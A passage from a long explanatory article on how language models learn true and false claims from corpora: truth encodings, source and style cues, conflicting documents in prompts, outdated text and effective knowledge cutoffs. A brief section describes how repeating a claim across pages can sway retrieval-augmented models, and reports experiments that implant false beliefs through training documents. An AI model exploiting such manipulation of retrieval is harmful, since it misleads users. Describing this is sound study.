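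Part of the result may simply reflect the model learning to say "no" more often, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on these questions, lowering the score to 31%.

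The toy experiment in the same paper controls where the statements come from. Its corpus contains equations written by several invented sources, each with its own label. Every operation has a true and a false meaning. For example, 3 and 2 might give 5 if the source adds correctly, or 1 if it subtracts by mistake. In one version, some sources are right at least 80% of the time on every operation and others at most 20% of the time. In the other, each source is reliable on some operations and unreliable on others, so the sources don't form a truthful group.

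Joshi and colleagues then tested the model on a source that had been reliable on three operations but had never used the fourth. When the corpus contained a truthful group, the model tended to give the true answer for this source on the fourth operation. Without such a group, it tended to give the false one, because the most similar source in training had been wrong about that operation. Probes also showed that the model computed both the true and the false answer whichever source it was imitating. This could explain why a little further training has a large effect, since it only has to change which answer the model gives.

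However, the experiment gives the model no way to tell which group is truthful. If the words "true" and "false" were swapped in the description of the operations, the corpus would still contain two groups of sources that disagree, and the model would learn them equally well. In practice, somebody has to identify the truthful group, as the experimenters did when they chose the answers for Alpaca. The toy world also has openly labelled sources and true and false answers that are equally easy to compute, neither of which is reliably found in real text. If no source states the truth on a subject, then under the hypothesis, the model has no way to find it.

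The second explanation does not depend on a shared style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that represents the first claim it reads as false can therefore predict the next one better.

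In 2,913 news articles, about 2.1% of the events that annotators labelled with certainty were "certain-false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place could count as "certain-false", so the figures are weak evidence of how often false claims cluster.

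Their toy experiment is more informative. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example in words would be "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If the number of possible attributes is very large, a model that can tell the two cases apart from the first pair lowers its loss on the last token by

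H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This saving is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when half of the texts are true. When 99% are true, it is only 0.06 nats, but that was still enough for a small transformer to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones.

The model learned in two stages. In the 99% version, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps and then predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. A simple classifier began to separate true texts from false ones in the model's activations only after about 7,500 steps. Around the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute when the first pair was false, which lowered its loss.

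Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the separation arises. The network combines the attribute it has memorised for the first subject with the attribute in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step scales every vector to a standard length, which enlarges what remains of the short vector and makes the next prediction more confident. True and false texts end up on different sides of a flat boundary, which is what "linear encoding" means.

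A real model, Llama 3 8B, behaved similarly on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Moving the model's activations in the direction from "false" to "true" made the correct answer more probable again, which suggests the model uses this direction when it answers.

But "true" in this toy world means the attribute that the corpus gives most often for a subject, and the false attributes are random, so the corpus contains only scattered errors. If most documents shared one mistake, the same mechanism would presumably encode the mistake as "true" and its correction as "false". Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods aren't uniformly random, and present their mechanism as one of several that could produce such an encoding.

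Other studies have found limits to these encodings. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent "truth direction" in only some models, depending on their capability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when a model has to work out intermediate results to judge a statement. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial changes in wording weaken the separation between true and false statements, and models rely on a statement's resemblance to their training text. An internal signal that seems to track truth may therefore often reflect how familiar the text is.

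### What is true and what sounds true

Most true statements also sound true, so it is hard to tell which property a model is using. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, separated the two with statements whose truth is surprising. They showed a model easy examples, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false, then asked about claims such as "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper", which is true but may sound false. A second test used common misconceptions. After examples such as "Crocodiles are reptiles", labelled true, the model had to judge "Frogs are reptiles", which is false. The two tests contained 287 and 277 claims.

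Wen and colleagues ran these tests on saved copies of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open model family, from many points in pretraining. The models switched back and forth, sometimes within a short stretch of training, between following what was true and following what sounded true, rather than starting with the latter and gradually improving.

Their other tests show how abrupt such switches can be. In one, the answers to a series of addition and subtraction problems were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout pretraining.

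A single further training step hardly changed the results, so the switching isn't just noise from the last few documents. Averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the switching but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which dominates. They made results on the arithmetic test more stable by choosing the training text for it, but they didn't try this for the tests of truth.

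These tests may understate what the models had learned. The examples in the prompt all fit both judging whether a claim is true and judging whether it sounds true. A model could have stored the fact about silver and still answered "false" because it was judging whether the claim sounded true. Even so, two copies of a model trained on nearly the same text can treat the same claim differently, so the corpus doesn't fully determine the answer.

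### Slips and shared mistakes in human text

Human text contains both scattered errors and copied ones, and they affect a model differently. Suppose that 1,000 documents give the year of a treaty, and only 400 have it right. In one corpus, the other 600 are split evenly among 60 wrong years. In another, all 600 copied the same wrong year from a popular book. A model that matches frequencies gives the right year a probability of 0.4 in both cases. But greedy decoding gives the right year in the first case, where each wrong year has a probability of only 0.01, and the wrong year in the second, where that year has a probability of 0.6.

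Partial versions of greedy decoding have a similar effect. Developers can set a temperature, τ, for sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 0.5, it squares the probabilities, and the chance of the right year becomes

0.4² / (0.4² + 60 × 0.01²) ≈ 96%

with scattered slips, but only

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31%

with the shared mistake. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model learned from. It proves that the model can do better than every one of them, as long as the vote itself does better than the best expert. This condition fails when most of the experts make the same mistake.

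So a model is protected from random slips mostly because the correct version outnumbers each error, and the pull that Krestnikov measured would add a little to that protection. But if only two documents mention a treaty and one has a typing error, there is no majority to correct it. People's slips also aren't perfectly random. Someone who means 1867 is more likely to type 1876 than 1423, and Krestnikov's one-digit test suggests that a model can learn such habits. Too many errors do harm even when they vary. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a small model's accuracy fell steadily once flawed solutions to mathematics problems made up more than a quarter of the examples in its further training.

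Shared mistakes are common in human writing because authors copy from one another, learn from the same textbooks and use the same faulty methods. Examples include the imitative falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests and news stories that a government scripts for many outlets. These errors are harder to notice because sources that share a mistake appear to confirm one another. Krestnikov points out that coordinated errors would get past a filter that checks for diversity.

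Text that conflicts with a coherent error might weaken the error's effect on a model. When Krestnikov added checking steps to problems with a false rule, the smallest model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. Krestnikov measured this only with the pairwise test, which may exaggerate the effect. If the result is right, a developer could reduce the influence of a shared mistake by including measurements or calculations that conflict with it, even without finding every document that repeats it.

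## How models weigh sources and style

Suppose half the documents about a treaty date it to 1867 and half to 1868. A model that only matched frequencies would give each year a probability of 0.5, but a real model may favour one year because of where the documents supporting it appeared or how they are written. A source cue is a feature of a text, such as its publisher, style or spelling, that signals how far to trust it.

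Source cues can improve a model's predictions. In an invented corpus, agency web pages agree with most other documents on 90% of questions, and forum posts do so on 60%. On a question with two possible answers, one page says A and one post says B. The chance that the page agrees with the other documents and the post doesn't is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that other documents say A is

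0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 86%

even though each answer appears once.

A model could use such a cue during training, when the conflicting claims are in separate documents and learning from them changes its weights. It could also use one while answering, when both documents are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. Evidence about one case doesn't establish what happens in the other.

### Learning from conflicting biographies

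Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied how style affects training. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. For every comparison, each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed on all five facts. For example, one newspaper-style text has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style text has her born in Paris in 1803.

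The team then trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on these biographies and tested it with short statements of both versions. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model gave the first style's version a higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | Score for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
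| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

These preferences are moderate, and they vary with the kind of fact. The newspaper version beat the novel version in 80.1% of tests on birth dates but only 55.0% of tests on employers. Good spelling had an advantage for birth dates (74.5%) but none for degree subjects (48.1%).

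To test whether a model just repeats the version that matches the style of the question, Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, as did Pythia-6.9B, which had the strongest preference at 77.3%. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

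The word "preference" may suggest more than the experiment shows. LLaMA2 also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when no biographies conflicted, perhaps because the formal texts stated the facts more plainly. If so, the model could learn from them more easily without assessing their reliability.

### Agreement with the majority of documents

Li and colleagues propose instead that a model learns which features mark text that agrees with most other text, and then learns more from documents with those features.

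They tested this with two groups of invented newspaper names, which had no reputation from pretraining. For some of the people, the training data contained one biography from each group plus others with no named source, and the team varied how many of these extra biographies supported each version. The remaining people had only one biography from each group, so the two versions were equally frequent.

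When the extra biographies were evenly split between the two groups of newspapers, the model had almost no preference between the groups' versions of the remaining people's lives. The more often the biographies agreed with the first group, the more often the model favoured that group's version. It had learned a source's record on some people and applied it to others. The same thing happened when the cue was an issue number above or below 1,000, so the model could learn more than a list of names.

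The cue's position mattered too. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations did not separate the two groups. A name at the end comes too late to affect how the model processes the facts before it, so a developer who wants to label sources should probably put the label first.

Finally, the team used the same method on newspaper and novel styles. An even split in the supporting biographies removed the model's preference for newspaper style, and a 9:1 split in favour of novel style reversed it. Ease of learning can't readily explain this reversal.

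The preference therefore seems to follow agreement between documents, which is only sometimes a sign of truth. If most of a corpus repeats a coherent error, the sources that repeat it will look reliable. Li and colleagues used invented biographies and pretrained models. They didn't train a model from scratch on an altered corpus, so they can only infer that real models came to prefer formal text in this way.

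### Conflicting documents in a prompt

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models respond when the conflicting documents are in the prompt. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or thing. The tables differed in one fact, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values.

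The sources were invented too: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. For each of 7,440 conflicts, the team measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

A model might give A a probability of 50% without sources. If that rises to 65% when an agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The team presented the tables in both orders because models often favour a particular place in the order.

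Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without, and all tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when offered it, although nothing in the prompt besides the sources could settle the conflict.

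Tone also affects how a model treats a claim in a prompt. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 forms. Formal wording and appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, but so was the tone people use with small children. Models therefore can't be relying only on formality to judge credibility, since that tone is informal.

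Models also respond unevenly to explicit statements about a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the stated reliability was 90%. Following a source described as 90% reliable can be reasonable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 0% of the time. This is harder to defend, because that description should have made the answer less likely.

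### Why repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues also set one government table against two identical tables from social media. When the two copies came from different users, every model switched to the social media answer, and the source preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points. The second user could count as extra evidence, so the team repeated the test with both copies from the same user. The models still switched, with an average shift of 30.0 points.

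In a third version, one table named both users as its sources. It contained as much support as the two separate tables, but the average shift was only 6.2 points and the models kept their preference for the government. The models were mostly responding to the repeated text and gave little weight to the number of people behind it. This makes retrieval vulnerable to anyone who posts the same claim on many pages. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

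The team's remedy trains a copy of a model to answer as the original would if nothing were repeated. Using KL, the measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, the training loss is

loss = 0.2 · KL(original without repetition ‖ copy without repetition) + 0.8 · KL(original without repetition ‖ copy with repetition)

The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The team applied this to Gemma-3-4B, training with newspapers and individuals as sources and testing with government and social media sources. They also added an instruction to consider credibility.

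With the remedy, repetition no longer outweighed the source on average. Repeating an unattributed table shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points without the remedy and 9.55 points with it, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for government over unattributed information fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of its original size. For government against social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

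This result comes from one small model forced to choose between neat tables. The remedy also preserves the original ranking whether or not that ranking is right. Judging sources better is a separate problem, and *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a simple attempt that barely helped. When a model assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, its TruthfulQA score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

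### Labelling sources during training

A developer could label each training document and let the model learn which labels deserve weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen in a small artificial setting. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about them. Separate training texts defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings that served as tags. Definitions always matched the answers in the corpus when they had the first tag and never when they had the second.

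In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. It later answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict their wording about equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions. The team calls this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned from later text.

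The tags had no effect when they were right only half the time, and had more effect as they became more reliable. But at 95% reliability, the model adopted false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag. A model can therefore adopt a source's occasional mistakes because the source is usually right.

When the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, a tag it had never seen worked better than the reliable tag, which doesn't fit a simple account of trust. The team couldn't explain this result, which didn't occur when the model trained on both stages together.

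Pretraining with real labels has aimed instead to speed up training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% because a model always trained with them did badly without them. They computed the loss only on the document's own text.

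A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training, which needed 50% more text to reach the same average. The effect on factual accuracy is less clear. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose only from 36.1% to 36.3%. Each model was trained once, and with up to 1,000 questions per test, chance alone gives each score a margin of error of about three points.

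The actual domain names hardly mattered. Replacing each with a random string gave the same average score, and short topic labels written by another model did almost as well. The model could still have learned which random strings marked useful sources, as in the experiment with aliases. But Gao and colleagues also suggest that labels may just help a model group its training documents, without learning which groups are better.

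Labels also had some effect on answers. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt included the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it included the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Made-up addresses also worked, so anyone who writes the prompt can get the benefit of a reputable source without having one.

Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pretraining, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. Web addresses may have helped partly because they are more detailed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain and the rest of the address each helped, and that finer-grained labels gave models better representations of a document's topic. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work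 for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, which contained little text from which to infer the missing label's information. This could matter for factual questions, many of which are short.

These pretraining studies measured general performance and training speed. They didn't test which claim a model adopts when two sources conflict, so they can't show that labels make a model follow the more accurate source. Gao and colleagues also didn't test whether the benefits last through post-training.

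More recent work suggests that a label can fail to stop a model from learning a false claim, even when the label's meaning is obvious to a human reader. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes models trained on documents that both made and repeatedly denied false claims. The models still treated the claims as true, even when the documents were presented as fiction or attributed to a debunked conspiracy website. After training on denials of the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a 100-metre gold medal, they still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur runner. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the average rate of belief to 39.9%.

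The form of the warning may matter. In an informal follow-up, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that a bare statement that a document was false had little effect on models' belief in it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced belief significantly. This would make sense if a label works only when the model has already seen how such text relates to other documents. Even then, recognising a text as suspicious may not stop a model from adopting its claims. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many training documents as obviously machine-written and still adopted their claims after training on them.

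### A polished falsehood and a misspelled truth

Suppose a spill at a chemical plant sends three workers to hospital. A government agency publishes a well-written report saying that nobody was hurt, while a colleague of the three reports their injuries in a forum post full of spelling mistakes.

A quality filter could keep the post out of the corpus. If both texts enter it, the report has the advantage in style and spelling. Labelling the publisher could make things worse, because the agency's usual accuracy would give this report more weight, much as the good tag gave more weight to false definitions. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested would also tend to favour the agency if both texts were in a prompt. Two copies of the worker's post might reverse that preference, but two copies of a baseless rumour would do the same.

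The problem is that a source's average record can be a poor guide to a particular claim. The agency from the earlier example was right 90% of the time and the forum 60%, which gave the agency's answer a probability of 86%. Suppose, however, that agencies are right only 30% of the time about accidents they failed to prevent, and that workers who were present are right 80% of the time. The probability of the agency's answer is then

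(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

A single label for each publisher can't show that an agency is less reliable about its own failures than about other subjects. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that the designers of Learn2Discern, a test that attributes altered answers to real news sites, acknowledge that rating whole sources has this limit. A model could in principle learn the difference, but only if its corpus covers enough past accidents where the truth came out and later documents recorded it. A label such as "eyewitness" would help only if someone had checked that the writer was there.

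Someone also has to decide which sources count as reliable. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared models' treatment of news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and acknowledged that these ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that outside interests can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible. They therefore don't recommend training models to follow one fixed ranking.

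*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes separating a source's authority from how persuasively it writes. For the spill, researchers could keep both claims the same but swap the prose styles, so that the worker's account is well written and the agency's is badly written. They could then add or remove independent evidence, such as hospital records, and count how often the model switches to the better-supported account and how often it switches for no good reason.

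## Outdated sources

A careful government agency can publish a page that is accurate today and wrong next year because the official it names has left office. A ten-year-old page from a reliable publisher looks as trustworthy as a new one, so source cues such as reputation and prose style do little to protect a model from outdated text. More depends on how much old text the corpus contains, whether that text shows its date, and why it became outdated.

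### Changed facts, overturned beliefs and retracted papers

Some statements become outdated because the world changes. "Adams is the minister of health" was true until Adams left office, and it remains true of that period. An old page that names Adams and a new one that names a successor don't contradict each other, because they describe different dates.

Other statements were wrong from the start, although most experts believed them. Until around 1990, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Health authorities now advise putting them on their backs, because babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly. Sleeping on the front was just as dangerous in 1980, so adding a date to a question changes only some answers. A model should give the old advice if a user asks what doctors advised in 1980, but it should answer no if the user asks whether that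 advice was safe then.

Journals also retract papers, which means formally withdrawing them so that readers stop relying on them. In 2010, for example, the medical journal *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper that had suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. A retracted paper's findings aren't always false, because journals also retract papers for other reasons, such as missing ethical approval.

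Retractions are especially hard to learn from a corpus because they remove evidence without supplying another answer. When a minister leaves office, new pages name the successor, which gives the model an alternative to the old name. A retraction may add only a short notice, while the articles that cited the paper stay unchanged. Suppose 100 documents repeat a paper's finding, one notice retracts it, and nothing else in the corpus addresses the question. The finding still has a corpus share of 100%, because the notice doesn't give a different result. Even a notice that calls the finding false might not help much, because models have learned to treat claims as true from documents that repeatedly denied them.

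Real cases can combine these kinds of change. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and didn't mention that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024. The team's tests suggest that the model's training text ends around October 2023, so it couldn't have learned the new limit, though it could still have warned the user that such limits change. The limit is a legal rule, so its revision is a change in fact, but regulators usually tighten such rules because an earlier belief about safety was wrong. Location matters too, since an EU limit doesn't apply to a factory in Ohio.

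### When most pages are old

Outdated text can outnumber current text even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that 200 web pages a year correctly name the current holder of a public post. Adams held the post for nine years, and Baker took over one year before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its corpus ends. Over those ten years, 1,800 pages named Adams and 200 named Baker.

A model that matches these frequencies gives Adams a probability of 0.9, and with greedy decoding it names Adams every time. If people keep writing about the post at the same rate, Baker will need nine years in office to be named in the data as often as Adams. In practice, a new appointment attracts extra news coverage, which would shorten that time.

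Dates can resolve the conflict. If each page shows its year and the model uses it, the model can predict the name perfectly, which lowers its average loss on the name from 0.33 nats to zero. Training therefore gives the model a reason to learn which name goes with which year. But this may not help a user whose question contains no date:

| Question | What the model should answer | What the page counts favour |
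|---|---|---|
| Who held the post five years before the cutoff? | Adams | Adams |
| Who held the post in the final year before the cutoff? | Baker | Baker if the pages show their dates, otherwise Adams |
| Who holds the post? | Baker, with the date of its information | Adams |
| Who holds the post two years after the cutoff? | That it can't know, and that Baker was the last holder it learned of | Adams or Baker |

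Questions that don't mention a date are the most common and the most likely to get a wrong answer, because they resemble undated pages, and most of those pages are old.

Collecting the web repeatedly makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a developer saves a snapshot of the web at the end of each year, every page stays online, and nobody removes the duplicates. After ten years, a page from the first year appears in ten snapshots, and a page from the last year in only one. The corpus then contains 10,800 copies that name Adams and only 200 that name Baker, so Baker's share has fallen from 10% to 1.8%.

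The web article *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes conflicting figures for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Many sources put it at 1,622 metres. A 2016 survey found that it was only 1,611 metres, but some government websites still gave the old figure more than eight years later. Asked to complete a sentence about the height, a version of GPT-3.5 gave the new figure a probability of 75.29% and the old one 23.68%.

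GPT-4o did better, giving the new figure a probability of 99.3%. But when the prompt began with an irrelevant remark about having $1,622 in a bank account, the old figure became the more likely answer, at 67.9%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave the new figure when the prompt mentioned the bank balance, and described the old one as outdated. But it then used the old figure in a table of the highest points in each Australian state. These are informal tests of one mountain on models that their makers have since replaced, but they show that an outdated figure can stay in a model's weights after the model has learned the correction, and that a small change in the prompt can make the model output the old figure again.

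### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually state one knowledge cutoff for a model, but the model's information on a particular subject can be older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. In its example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023, unaware that its effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

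To find effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, the team collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of its most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the start of every version. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and is calculated from the average loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity, after some adjustment for outliers. Several neighboring months sometimes have similarly low perplexity, so the date is approximate.

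The training corpus for RedPajamas, a family of open models, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted the version from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, whose snapshots contain a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia pages on other websites. Another corpus contained such copies even though its makers had excluded wikipedia.org entirely.

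Software for removing duplicates missed many of them, including pairs of documents that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. In one case, removing duplicates made models' information older. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers deliberately included three times, and models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff close to that month. Models trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff, because the software had removed the deliberate copies of the March 2020 version and left many accidental copies of older ones.

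Perplexity measures how familiar a text's wording is, so these results don't directly show which facts a model will give. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested models' answers instead. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They then compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2, whose stated cutoff is September 2022, scored highest on the answers for 2019. The team checked 200 of the questions by hand and found 92.5% of them sound, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the three-year gap.

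Pęzik and colleagues tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose events that nobody could have predicted with confidence, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates after which the average score dropped sharply. The table shows three of the results.

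| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates of the drops | Average score in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops may reflect separate stages of training, with less text added in the later ones. But five of the models they tested, from four companies, had their first drop in the same month, February 2023. Something the models share, such as the web text they learned from or the questions in the test, would explain this more easily than five similar training schedules. For example, people may keep writing about an event for years, which would give the events of 2021 more time to accumulate documents than those of 2024.

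Refusals also affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 28.7% of questions about the first period and 46.8% about the second, and some of those refusals may concern facts it had learned. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year before the date its developer, xAI, stated. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff.

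### Models trained only on old text

Modern corpora mix old and new text, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the old text. Historical models make this easier to study, because their developers train them only on text written before a chosen date. A modern model playing a historical character still has later knowledge, which a historical model lacks. When researchers asked a modern model to play Darwin, its internal state hardly changed.

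In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-weight model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the corpus. To avoid introducing modern ideas in post-training, the team required every example answer to use only words from an old source document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

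The team then measured how surprising the model found 2,344 historical events, taken from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. Each prompt asked what the model thought about an event and gave a short description and the year. The measure uses the probabilities q that the model gave to the tokens in the description and year:

surprise = −(sum of ln q) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

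Dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits. Dividing by the length in bytes, where a byte is about one English letter, lets us compare long and short descriptions, as well as models that split text into tokens differently.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. For a description of 100 letters, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later description roughly 130 billion times less probable. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise around 1913, and its bits per byte fell slightly for more recent events.

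New words explain some of the difference. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would give a sentence about television a low probability even if the event it described had never happened. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured the effect of vocabulary with models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. In otherwise matching sentences, the largest model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words that came into use later than for words from the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. A rise in surprise therefore shows that a model hasn't learned much later text, but not how much of the rise comes from unfamiliar words and how much from unfamiliar facts.

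Luo and colleagues also asked historical models to explain events and say when they happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could identify, and had the same Gemini model judge the answers. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed test required only the extra information. The table compares a post-trained version of TypewriterLM with the post-trained Talkie-1930, a larger historical model.

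| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

The low figures for later events don't prove that the corpora are free of text about those events. TypewriterLM passed the strict test on only 6.2% of the events before 1913, many of which its corpus presumably covers, so it would probably also fail to recall most later events that its corpus did mention.

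Some later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version of the model described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running publications that the library's records had dated by their first volume. One was an annual report on mineral resources that began in 1882, and the other was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

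Talkie-1930 has the same problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained this 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and used software to filter the corpus for anachronisms. They tested it on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Events after the cutoff were harder for the model to predict, with the difficulty rising most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off. But when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Roosevelt won his first presidential election in 1932, so the answer must have come from later text. The model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

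Ranke-4B is a family of historical models, built by a team of economic historians, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In an online discussion about the risk of later text leaking into the training data, DGoettlich, who works on the models, explained that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). This keeps out more of the modern text but also discards some genuine old text.

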